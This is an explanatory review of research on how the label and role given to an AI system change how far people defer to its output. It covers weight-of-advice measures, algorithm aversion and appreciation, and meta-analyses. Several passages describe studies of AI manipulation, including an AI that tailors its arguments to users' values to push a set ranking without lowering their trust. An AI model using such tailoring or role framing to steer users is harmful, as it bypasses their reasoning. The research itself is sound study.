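# How the framed role of an AI system changes its influence over human judgment

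## What is a framed role, and how is deference to an AI measured?

The framed role of an AI system is the role in which a company, interface or experimenter presents it, such as adviser, curator, teammate, employee or decision-maker. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study whether this framing changes how much people defer to the system's output, even when the output stays the same. This also matters for AI safety, because anyone testing whether an AI model can persuade or manipulate people must decide how to describe it to participants.

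Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked finance managers to review and sign off budget documents with errors built in. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and had a place on the department's organisational chart. The budgets were identical, so only the description of the AI differed. Among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts, those told about ALEX-3 checked the work less carefully and let more mistakes through.

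A label-only experiment like this one shows every group the same output and changes only the description of its source. Here the descriptions differed in more than the name. The tool wording made the manager the author of the drafts, while the employee wording made the manager a supervisor reading someone else's work. ALEX-3 was also described as having six months' service, while the tool was described as new. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the groups.

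### Label, function and authority

People usually use an AI's "role" to mean some mixture of its label, its function and its authority. The label is what people are told the AI is. The function is what it does in the task, such as listing evidence, recommending, ranking, drafting or deciding. Authority is the right to make the final decision. A firm can change the label without changing the other two, and it can give a system the power to approve payments while still calling it an assistant.

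Researchers often use "role" to mean both what a model is called and what it does. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and sorts them into 17 recurring arrangements. It defines a role as the position or function assigned to the model, which covers both meanings. Consumer products also combine the two. The paper gives the example of duck.ai, a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo, where a setting turns the model into a brainstorming partner, an editor or a teacher. Choosing "teacher" presumably changes the model's name and behaviour at once.

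In the framework they present in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish an activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn a contribution into a decision with consequences. They attach authority to particular actions, so an AI may be allowed to propose a hypothesis but not to launch the experiment. They note that labels such as "critic" or "planner" can leave decision rights unspecified. An AI critic, for example, may spot a flaw but have no power to stop the work.

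Four roles recur in the experiments. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three of them by who makes the final decision. An adviser makes a recommendation to a person, such as an investor, who then decides. A peer and a person each form a judgment, and a rule combines the two, such as taking the more confident answer. A decision-maker acts on its own under human supervision, as in Waymo's driverless taxis, which handle normal driving while remote staff help in unusual situations. *Beyond Chat* (Zhou, 2025) describes the fourth role, the curator, which filters, synthesises and explains information, and gives the research tools Perplexity, Consensus and Elicit as examples.

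| Role | Label (what people hear) | Function (what the AI does) | Authority (who has the last word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | "an adviser", "a recommendation" | Offers an estimate or recommends an option | The person, who may ignore it |
| Curator | "a research assistant", "a guide to the evidence" | Selects, ranks and summarises what the person sees | The person, but over material the AI selected |
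| Peer | "a teammate", "a partner" | Forms a judgment alongside the person's | Shared, under a rule that combines both judgments |
| Decision-maker | "the system decides" | Decides, and often acts | The AI, unless a supervisor steps in |

Other papers classify the roles differently. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan propose four roles for AI in ethical behaviour: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, uses assistant, arbiter and manager. When the system is an arbiter, it makes the decision and a worker has to explain it to the customer, so the worker can be held accountable for a decision they had no authority to make.

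"Employee" fits no single row because the title covers several functions, with authority that varies from one action to the next. Wiles and colleagues give the example of an imaginary accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine invoices for payment without human involvement, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs.

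The last column of the table is also less reliable than it looks, particularly for the curator. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economics of delegation between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is the control that comes from initiative and information. As Zheng and colleagues observe, whoever controls which evidence or alternatives reach the decider can shape the decision without the right to approve it. They regard human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Drafting raises a similar problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act, but it also cites evidence that AI suggestions affect what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

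### The judge-advisor system and the weight of advice

A person defers to an AI when their judgment or action moves towards its output, or when they fail to check or correct that output. The standard way to measure deference is the judge-advisor system, which dates from 1995. A participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then estimates again. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, showed them the advice "163 pounds", and let them revise their guess. People who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved further towards it than people who were told it came from earlier participants.

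The score is the weight of advice, or WOA:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 150 pounds, reads advice of 163, and settles on 156. They moved 6 pounds out of a possible 13, so WOA is 6/13, or about 0.46. Staying at 150 would score 0, and switching to 163 would score 1.

When the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, the natural benchmark for the weight on advice is 0.5. Suppose their errors are independent and centred on zero, each with variance s². If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the variance of the combined estimate is (1 − w)²s² + w²s². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it falls to half of s² because the two errors partly cancel. If the adviser's errors have a different variance, t², the best weight is s²/(s² + t²), so an adviser with a quarter of the judge's error variance should get a weight of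 0.8.

Moving halfway toward the advice, a score of 0.5, is right when a single adviser is as good as the participant, but too little when the adviser is better. In Logg and colleagues' study, the advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, and the true weight was 164. A participant who knew this should have moved well over halfway.

Most people move less than that. Logg and colleagues found that people usually move 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice, which would take the participant in the example from 150 to about 154. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports a range of 0.2 to 0.3 from an early review and an average of 0.39 from a later meta-analysis. People discount advice from other humans too, so a participant who moves only a third of the way towards an AI's estimate may distrust AI or may simply be attached to their own first guess. Telling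 these apart requires a comparator, such as a human source or some non-AI material, whose influence can be measured against the AI's. Wiles and colleagues included one by telling a third group of managers that a human employee named Alex had drafted the budgets.

WOA is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. For example, a move from 162 to 164 with advice of 163 scores 2. WOA can also be negative. A participant who moves away from the same advice, from 150 to 147, scores about −0.23. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5 per cent, and Logg and colleagues follow common practice in resetting scores below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1. This is harmless for most purposes, but in a study of aversion it records active rejection as indifference. Some papers also print the formula with absolute values, which gives a move from 150 to 144 the same score as a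 move from 150 to 156.

A more serious problem is that averages hide how individuals respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a model that first distinguishes between ignoring the advice, adopting it outright and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a great deal, and in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised. A mean of 0.4 could describe a group in which everyone moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or one in which four people in ten adopt it outright and six ignore it. The difference matters for safety because in the second group, four in ten people would adopt a wrong answer from the AI unchanged.

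### Switches, missed errors, attitudes and money

Many decisions, such as whether a scan is normal or abnormal, have no scale, so WOA is of little use for them. The simplest substitute is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this ignores what the person thought beforehand. If a radiologist reads 100 scans, differs from the AI on 20 at first, and changes 5 of those readings to match it, agreement is 85 per cent, which looks like heavy reliance. The switch fraction, which counts only the initial disagreements, is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. Campagner and colleagues applied their own set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found that agreement as high as 81 per cent could occur with quite different degrees of influence on decisions.

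Neither WOA nor the switch fraction works when the person never forms a first answer, as is usually the case when someone reviews a draft. The natural measure is then how many errors the reviewer misses. Wiles and colleagues measured the share of planted errors that managers caught (recall) and the share of their flags that marked real errors (precision), and combined the two into a single score, F1. Automation bias means relying on an automated system so much that one follows its wrong output or misses what it fails to flag.

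Managers could also ask for an additional review. When the request cost nothing, 98 per cent of the control group made it. Requests fell to 45 per cent in another version, where managers earned money for asking if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost money for asking if they had caught most of them. An experiment in which a choice costs nothing can therefore be a weak guide to what people do when it has a cost.

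Studies of persuasion track attitudes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had participants rate their belief about a policy, financial or health question from 0 to 100, talk with a model, and then state their final position. Participants next chose whether to back that position, once in principle and once with money. The study compared the model with a set of information cards, both slanted towards one side. Attitude and action need to be measured separately because a person can move ten points on a scale and still decline to put any money behind the new opinion.

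### Why stated trust is a poor stand-in

Campagner and colleagues argue that trust, an attitude towards a system, should be kept separate from reliance, the observable act of following or overriding it. Someone can trust a system in general and overrule it on a case they know well. Asking people how far they trust the AI would be much easier than observing what they do, but it may not show how far they rely on it.

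An AI can influence people's decisions without a detectable change in how they rate it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 participants rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a predetermined ranking, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, while the recommendation and evidence stayed the same. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35 to 59 per cent and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Yet Rahman and colleagues detected no change in any of seven ratings of the AI, including trust, correctness and likeability. A study of this size could miss small changes in the ratings, but a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on decisions. Rahman and colleagues also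 cite a study with the opposite pattern, in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI but relied on it just as much.

### When deference is harmful

None of these scores measures whether deference helped. Campagner and colleagues sort decisions by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Deference helped if the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and did harm if they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Two rates from these patterns are worth reporting together: how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who start out right reject incorrect advice.

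The value of a persuasive label depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a label produces ten extra switches to the AI's answer on a yes-or-no task, spread evenly over the cases where the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is right in 80 per cent of those cases, people gain eight correct answers and lose two. If it is right in 40 per cent, they gain four and lose six. Gains and losses can't be counted this way when several answers are defensible, as with Rahman and colleagues' stocks. The remaining question is whose judgment the final ranking reflects.

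Influence can also be harmful because of how it works. Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the person is free to weigh. Harmful manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Akbulut and colleagues measure efficacy (how far beliefs or actions change) separately from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques). They call the first measure persuasive efficacy because it includes changes produced by good arguments as well as by manipulation.

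Deference is broader than either kind of influence. A manager who skims ALEX-3's budget because an employee has presumably checked it has encountered no argument or manipulative technique. The model's text is the same as under the tool label, so a count of manipulative cues would also be the same, but the number of uncorrected errors could differ.

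## Do people follow advice more or less when it comes from an AI?

In some experiments, people prefer a human source to an algorithm, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In others, people give advice more weight because they think an algorithm produced it, which is called algorithm appreciation. The best-known studies of the two effects seem to contradict each other, but their participants faced different decisions. In the aversion study, people decided whether an algorithm's forecasts would replace a human's. In the appreciation study, they mostly received the algorithm's advice and then gave their own final answer.

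### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants read the records of real past applicants, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same data. The researchers described the model as sophisticated and built by "thoughtful analysts".

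The first study had 361 participants in four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Another saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then moved on to ten paid forecasts, earning $1 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for all ten.

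People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. The result held in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. Even these people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

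Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people lose confidence in a model more readily than in a human after seeing errors. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the first study's control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing the human forecasts, which were worse, lowered confidence in the human in just one of four studies. People also expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2.

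The control groups in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people do not distrust algorithms in general, although later papers often cite the work as proof that they do. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, or were indifferent in the airline task. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, but the drop could be modest. In the largest study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 63 per cent bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had.

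People may also avoid algorithms partly because they are attached to their own judgment. In another of the five studies, participants who chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's picked the model more often than those who chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, though they warn against comparing across experiments. They also varied how easy the bonus was to earn. When an estimate within 20 percentiles earned the bonus, fewer people chose the model. Participants in this condition were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves.

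### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues separated distrust of algorithms from people's attachment to their own views by comparing two outside advisers. In their weight-guessing experiment, 202 participants were given 163 pounds as advice and read that it was either an algorithm's calculation from earlier participants' estimates or the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

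The average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

The pattern also held for less mathematical forecasts. Participants predicted where songwould rank on the Billboard Hot 100, and then how attractive and funny a person would find a potential date.

| Task | People compared | Human source | WOA, algorithm label | WOA, human label |
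|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song chart positions | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 other people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the attraction result. On average, these researchers expected participants to follow the human advice more by 14 percentage points, but participants had followed the algorithm more by 11 or 12 points.

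These gaps are large by the standards of advice research. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, reports that people move 32 per cent of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggests low quality and 48 per cent when it suggests high quality. The word "algorithm" made about as much difference, perhaps simply because participants read it as a sign of quality.

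People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the aversion studies and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without showing them any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's.

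People can follow an algorithm more than a person and still follow it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person picked at random from those 314. To be accurate, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They actually moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice by a wider margin.

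Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals who worked on US national security, alongside 301 members of the public recruited online. Besides the weight estimate, both groups gave probabilities for three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they were resisting advice in general more than distrusting algorithms in particular. This made their forecasts less accurate. Among people who received the algorithm's advice, the public forecast better than the professionals. That comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12 per cent chance to something that happened.

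### Harder tasks and worse advice

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether the difficulty of a task changes how much people follow advice from an algorithm compared with advice from other people. Across three experiments, 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and answered again. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people".

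In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct answer. Labeling it as coming from an algorithm raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, each participant saw both labels on different photographs, and the algorithm had a clear advantage only on the hard ones. Harder photographs made people rely more on both sources, which would make sense if they were less sure of their own answers, but that alone would not explain why reliance on the algorithm rose more than reliance on the crowd. Participants may have thought that software is better than people at counting hundreds of heads.

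The third experiment gave bad advice, twice the true number, on half of the photographs. Bad advice lowered the weight people gave to the crowd by 0.11 and the weight they gave to the algorithm by more than 0.14. This is a milder version of the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues found. By Bogert and colleagues' estimates, people given bad advice still gave more weight to the algorithm than to the crowd, but by a smaller margin.

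All of these tasks had a correct numerical answer, and the human advice came from a crowd or an ordinary participant. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm is, the most common answer, given by 42 per cent, was some kind of equation or calculation. People may prefer advice from "an algorithm" on numerical questions because they believe calculation suits such questions. That preference doesn't necessarily extend to medical, legal or moral advice, where the human alternative is usually a professional.

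### What the meta-analyses found

Three large meta-analyses cover a wider range of tasks. Qin and colleagues (*AI aversion or appreciation?*, 2025) tried to predict when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) examines how consumers respond to AI across labels, methods and time. Li, Lai and Wang (*From Tools to Agents*, 2025) looked for features of AI systems that make people accept them. All three meta-analyses subtract the human's score from the AI's, so a negative d means that people favoured the human.

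| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 effect sizes, 163 studies, 82,078 people | 0.27 where AI seems more capable and the task needs no personal treatment; −0.50 elsewhere |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 effect sizes, 172 studies, 76,142 people | −0.21 |
| Li, Lai and Wang | 287 effect sizes, 136 studies, 119,358 people | −0.15 |

The overall preference for humans is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a random person responding to the human source would be more favourable than a random person responding to the AI about 56 per cent of the time. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effect sizes from 82,751 participants and also found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. The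 four reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

The spread of effects matters more than the average. The analysis that Zehnle and colleagues published online gives a 95 per cent prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, from strong aversion to strong appreciation. The true effect in a new study would probably fall within this range. Their estimates of the variation between studies imply that roughly one setting in three would favour the AI.

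How readily people follow an AI's advice compared with a human's depends largely on whether the human is an expert. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect size was −0.27 when the human source was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. About four in five effect sizes came from comparisons with an expert. Logg and colleagues and Bogert and colleagues compared algorithms with lay people, which helps explain why they found no aversion to algorithms. Hou and Jung (2021) tested a related explanation by changing how the advisers were described.

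Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. MIT Sloan's account of the research gives sales forecasting as an example. The researchers had coders rate the decision context of each study on both points, and people preferred the AI only where both conditions held. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, moving the cut-offs between high and low ratings lowers the average for studies that met both conditions to 0.20 and leaves the averages for the other combinations between −0.36 and −0.70.

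The supplement also tests a rival explanation, that people accept AI for any task that calls for logical analysis. Analytical tasks with little need for personal treatment still averaged −0.20, so belief in the AI's superiority seems to matter more than the type of task. However, coders rather than participants judged the contexts. Beliefs about capability were also not randomly assigned across these studies, so contexts where AI seems capable may differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake. Even in the favourable group, the supplement's 80 per cent prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study there could still find aversion.

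### The AI's name, the study's design and its date

Zehnle and colleagues also compared the names that researchers gave to the AI. The average effect size was practically the same for "algorithms" (−0.24), "assistants" (−0.22) and "systems" (−0.17). It was −0.83 for "robots", but that average rests on only 13 effect sizes. This comparison is much weaker evidence about labels than an experiment that changes only the label, because studies of robots also differ from studies of algorithms in their tasks and in what the machine does. For example, one study might test a robot waiter and another a forecasting algorithm.

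The result also depends on the study design. Designs in which the same person responds to both the human and the AI gave an average of −0.38, twice the −0.19 from designs in which each person sees only one. Seeing the two side by side may draw attention to what the AI lacks. But direct comparison does not always produce aversion. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, 75 per cent chose the algorithm.

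Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.16 in studies with real incentives and −0.22 in those without. It was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in those that did not. Neither difference is statistically clear. Field studies, however, showed slightly more aversion than the rest, with an average of −0.25.

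Aversion to AI has weakened over time. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.47 for studies from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the latest period, judgments of the AI's performance or competence showed no aversion (0.02), but behaviour still favoured humans (−0.19). Li, Lai and Wang also found that acceptance rose by 0.02 of a standard deviation a year, after adjusting for other features of the studies. At that rate, an average gap of −0.15 would close in seven or eight years.

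Neither analysis shows why. People may have grown used to AI, the systems may have improved, or researchers may have moved on to tasks where people mind AI less. Each period contains different experiments with different participants, so the trend does not show that any individual changed their mind. Repeating an early experiment with the same wording and the same kind of participants would better test whether attitudes have changed.

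### Rating advice and acting on it

Another meta-analysis, by Freling, Janakiraman and their co-authors, divides studies by whether people must act on the advice. The American Marketing Association summarises it in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. Some studies treat people as bystanders, who evaluate what a human or an AI has produced, and others as decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, which the researchers call a "human superiority effect", but bystanders showed no significant preference. In the summary's example, people rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's when they don't have to follow it, but are more likely to adopt one that a human recommends.

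This finding is about the human's role. An AI with the same label, function and authority could recommend the same diet, in the same words, to one person who will only rate the diet and another who will follow it. Only the second person bears the consequences if the diet is bad, and they may want an adviser who can understand their circumstances or answer for a mistake. A study in which people rate an AI's advice highly therefore can't establish that they would follow it.

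The same study found that preference for human advice weakens when a decision feels psychologically distant, for example because it has little personal relevance. This may help explain the experiments on algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues' participants did act on the advice, revising their answers when they could win money for accuracy, and they still followed the algorithm more. But misjudging a stranger's weight has few consequences for the person guessing.

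The contrast between bystanders and decision-makers calls for caution because it comes from comparing separate studies, and the two groups may have faced different material. Participants in bystander studies evaluate content, which could be an advertisement or an article, while those in decision-maker studies respond to recommendations. A stronger test would give everyone the same advice and randomly assign them to rate it or act on it.

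The other meta-analyses also give only partial support. Li, Lai and Wang found averages of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, with no clear difference between them. Behaviour was significantly less favourable to AI, by 0.27, only after they adjusted for the other features of each study. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, behaviour (−0.22) fell between judgments of competence (−0.11) and feelings (−0.31). These categories don't exactly match the split between bystanders and decision-makers, because a patient who reports feeling uneasy about an AI's treatment plan is a decision-maker expressing an attitude.

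### What this implies for current language models

Most of this evidence predates the language models now in use. The latest articles in Qin and colleagues' analysis date from 2022, and the latest in Zehnle and colleagues' from 2023. The "AI" in these experiments was often a statistical model, a robot or a system that participants only read about. The near-zero aversion in the "most recent years" therefore applies to the period around ChatGPT's release, and the evidence can't show whether the trend has since continued, stopped or reversed.

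The form of the advice has changed too. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm gave only a number. Of the 440 effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, only 13 came from studies in which the AI explained its advice. A language model usually gives reasons, answers objections and adapts to the person asking. A user who is unsure about the source can judge the argument instead, which might make the label matter less. Fluent reasons might also make an AI's wrong answers easier to accept, but studies that provide only a number cannot detect this effect.

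Experience with errors is another difference. Logg and colleagues deliberately studied people who had no information about the algorithm's record. Many people have now caught a chatbot in a mistake, which makes them more like the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study who had seen the model make forecasts. They may not react the same way, though, because those participants received the correct answer after every forecast, whereas people who ask a chatbot for advice often never learn whether it was right.

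*Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a 2023 study of persuasive content, used generative AI and found a bias in favour of human work rather than against AI work. Knowing that AI had helped to create a piece of content did not change how good people thought it was. This fits the result for bystanders, since participants judged the content but did not have to act on it.

Experiments from 2026 are closer to how people use AI now, but they don't compare AI advice with advice labelled as human. Akbulut and colleagues' study had no human adviser, so its results show only how persuasive the AI was compared with reading. Rahman and colleagues varied how the AI argued and told no participants that a human was advising them, so the effect they found came from the conversation. The older experiments showed participants a number and a label on a screen, so they could not test the effect of conversation.

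## Can the description of the adviser alone reverse the result?

The same questions can produce algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion, depending on how the experimenter describes the human and the algorithm. Hou and Jung (2021) showed this in *Who Is the Expert?* by running nearly the same experiment twice. They started from the observation that earlier studies finding aversion had usually compared an algorithm with a doctor or another expert, while those finding appreciation had compared it with "other people" or earlier participants.

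The examples below come from their comparison and cover work by Promberger and Baron, Castelo and colleagues, Önkal and colleagues, Gunaratne and colleagues, and Logg and colleagues.

| Study | Human source | Algorithmic source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promberger and Baron (2006) | A physician | A computer program | Aversion |
| Castelo and colleagues (2019) | A very well qualified person | An algorithm | Aversion |
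| Önkal and colleagues (2009) | A financial expert who predicts share prices well | A statistical model that predicts them well | Aversion |
| Gunaratne and colleagues (2018) | The average choice of other people in the study | A recommendation based on recent research | Appreciation |
| Logg and colleagues (2019) | Another participant | An algorithm | Appreciation |

This pattern can't show that the descriptions caused the results, because the tasks differed too. Some results also fit it poorly. For example, Önkal and colleagues credited both sources with good predictions, but people still favoured the expert. Bigman and Gray's studies of moral decisions give a clearer hint that the description matters. Participants were usually averse to a computer making these decisions, but they favoured it when told that it had a 95 per cent success rate and a doctor had 75 per cent.

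*Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) reviews 84 experiments from 29 publications and also concludes that the human's expertise matters. Other factors include the social distance between the user and the human, the algorithm's performance, and how much the algorithm does without human involvement.

### The same questions, two results

Hou and Jung recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them questions with answers from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how many of the shapes in a picture were green triangles. Others were about creativity, such as how many people out of 100 would find one abstract painting more creative than another. After each answer, participants saw an adviser's suggestion and answered again. Everyone worked with both human and algorithmic advisers on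 both types of question.

The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. It therefore contained no information about the right answer and was never far enough from the participant's answer to look absurd. If people moved further towards one adviser than another, the reason had to be the adviser's name, description or picture. Hou and Jung's measure, the "influence factor", has the same formula as the weight of advice (WOA).

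| | Human adviser | WOA | Algorithmic adviser | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (47 people) | "Another Mturker" who had "scored higher than most of the participants" in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | An "AI" that had done the same | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2 (36 people) | "A group of experts" with years of experience in art education and creativity | 0.58 | "An algorithm" made by aggregating several Mechanical Turk workers' responses | 0.45 |

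The algorithm led by 0.12 in Experiment 1 and trailed by 0.13 in Experiment 2. This swing of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.05, based on the reported statistics, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The type of question made no detectable difference in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, the experts had a clear lead on the analytical questions and none on the creative ones. This contrast was significant in the standard test but just short of significance (p = 0.058) in a version that does not assume normally distributed data, and Hou and Jung treated it as unproven. If the contrast is real, it is strange, because the experts' stated experience was in art and creativity. Participants may have taken "experts" as a sign of general ability, regardless of their field.

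Hou and Jung changed both descriptions at once between their two experiments, so we can't tell from the reversal alone whether describing the human as stronger or the algorithm as weaker caused it. They also recruited separate groups for the two experiments instead of randomly assigning people between them.

They also kept only 47 of the 120 people recruited for Experiment 1 and 36 of the 120 recruited for Experiment 2. They had registered their exclusion rules in advance, after a pilot study in which many people dragged the answer slider at random. One rule removed anyone who scored below −0.5 or above 1.5 even once. If the suggestion was 6 points away, for example, a participant who moved just over 3 points in the opposite direction was excluded. This rule would remove careless participants, but also anyone who deliberately moved that far away from an adviser they distrusted.

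### Six advisers compared

Experiment 3 compared more descriptions. Hou and Jung recruited 408 people, kept 129, and randomly assigned each person one of three human advisers and one of three algorithmic ones. All the questions were analytical, and the experts' description no longer mentioned art. Participants also rated each adviser's competence on three questions, and Hou and Jung added the scores.

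| Adviser | Description | WOA | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A group with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer | Randomly picked from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm | Aggregates several workers' responses | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Person | Randomly picked from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
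| Mechanical Turk worker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

Averaged over these descriptions, algorithms had a WOA of 0.56 and humans 0.52, with no clear difference. But a study comparing only the AI with the Mechanical Turk worker would have found a gap of 0.20 in favor of the AI and reported algorithm appreciation, while one comparing only the aggregating algorithm with the experts would have found a gap of 0.18 in favor of the experts and reported algorithm aversion.

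Hou and Jung tested each pair as if it were a separate study. Of the nine pairs of a human and an algorithm, two showed appreciation, one showed aversion, two leaned one way or the other, and four were inconclusive. After they corrected for 15 comparisons among the six advisers, only two differences remained, both between the experts and another human. Experiment 3 is therefore good evidence that a description changes how far people follow a human. The contrast between Experiments 1 and 2 is stronger evidence than Experiment 3 that a description reverses the ranking of humans and algorithms.

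Average WOA varied by 0.28 across the human advisers but by only 0.10 across the algorithmic ones. The choice of human adviser could therefore determine whether a paper reports aversion or appreciation, even if participants in every study treated the AI the same way. This fits Zehnle and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

Advice research in general shows a similar effect. In the meta-analysis of the weight of advice, people moved 37 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described in neutral terms. This is closer to the 32 per cent for advisers described as low in quality than to the 48 per cent for those described as high in quality. Correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished lowers the figures for low, neutral and high quality to 29, 36 and 41 per cent. The participants' age, gender and culture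 made no detectable difference.

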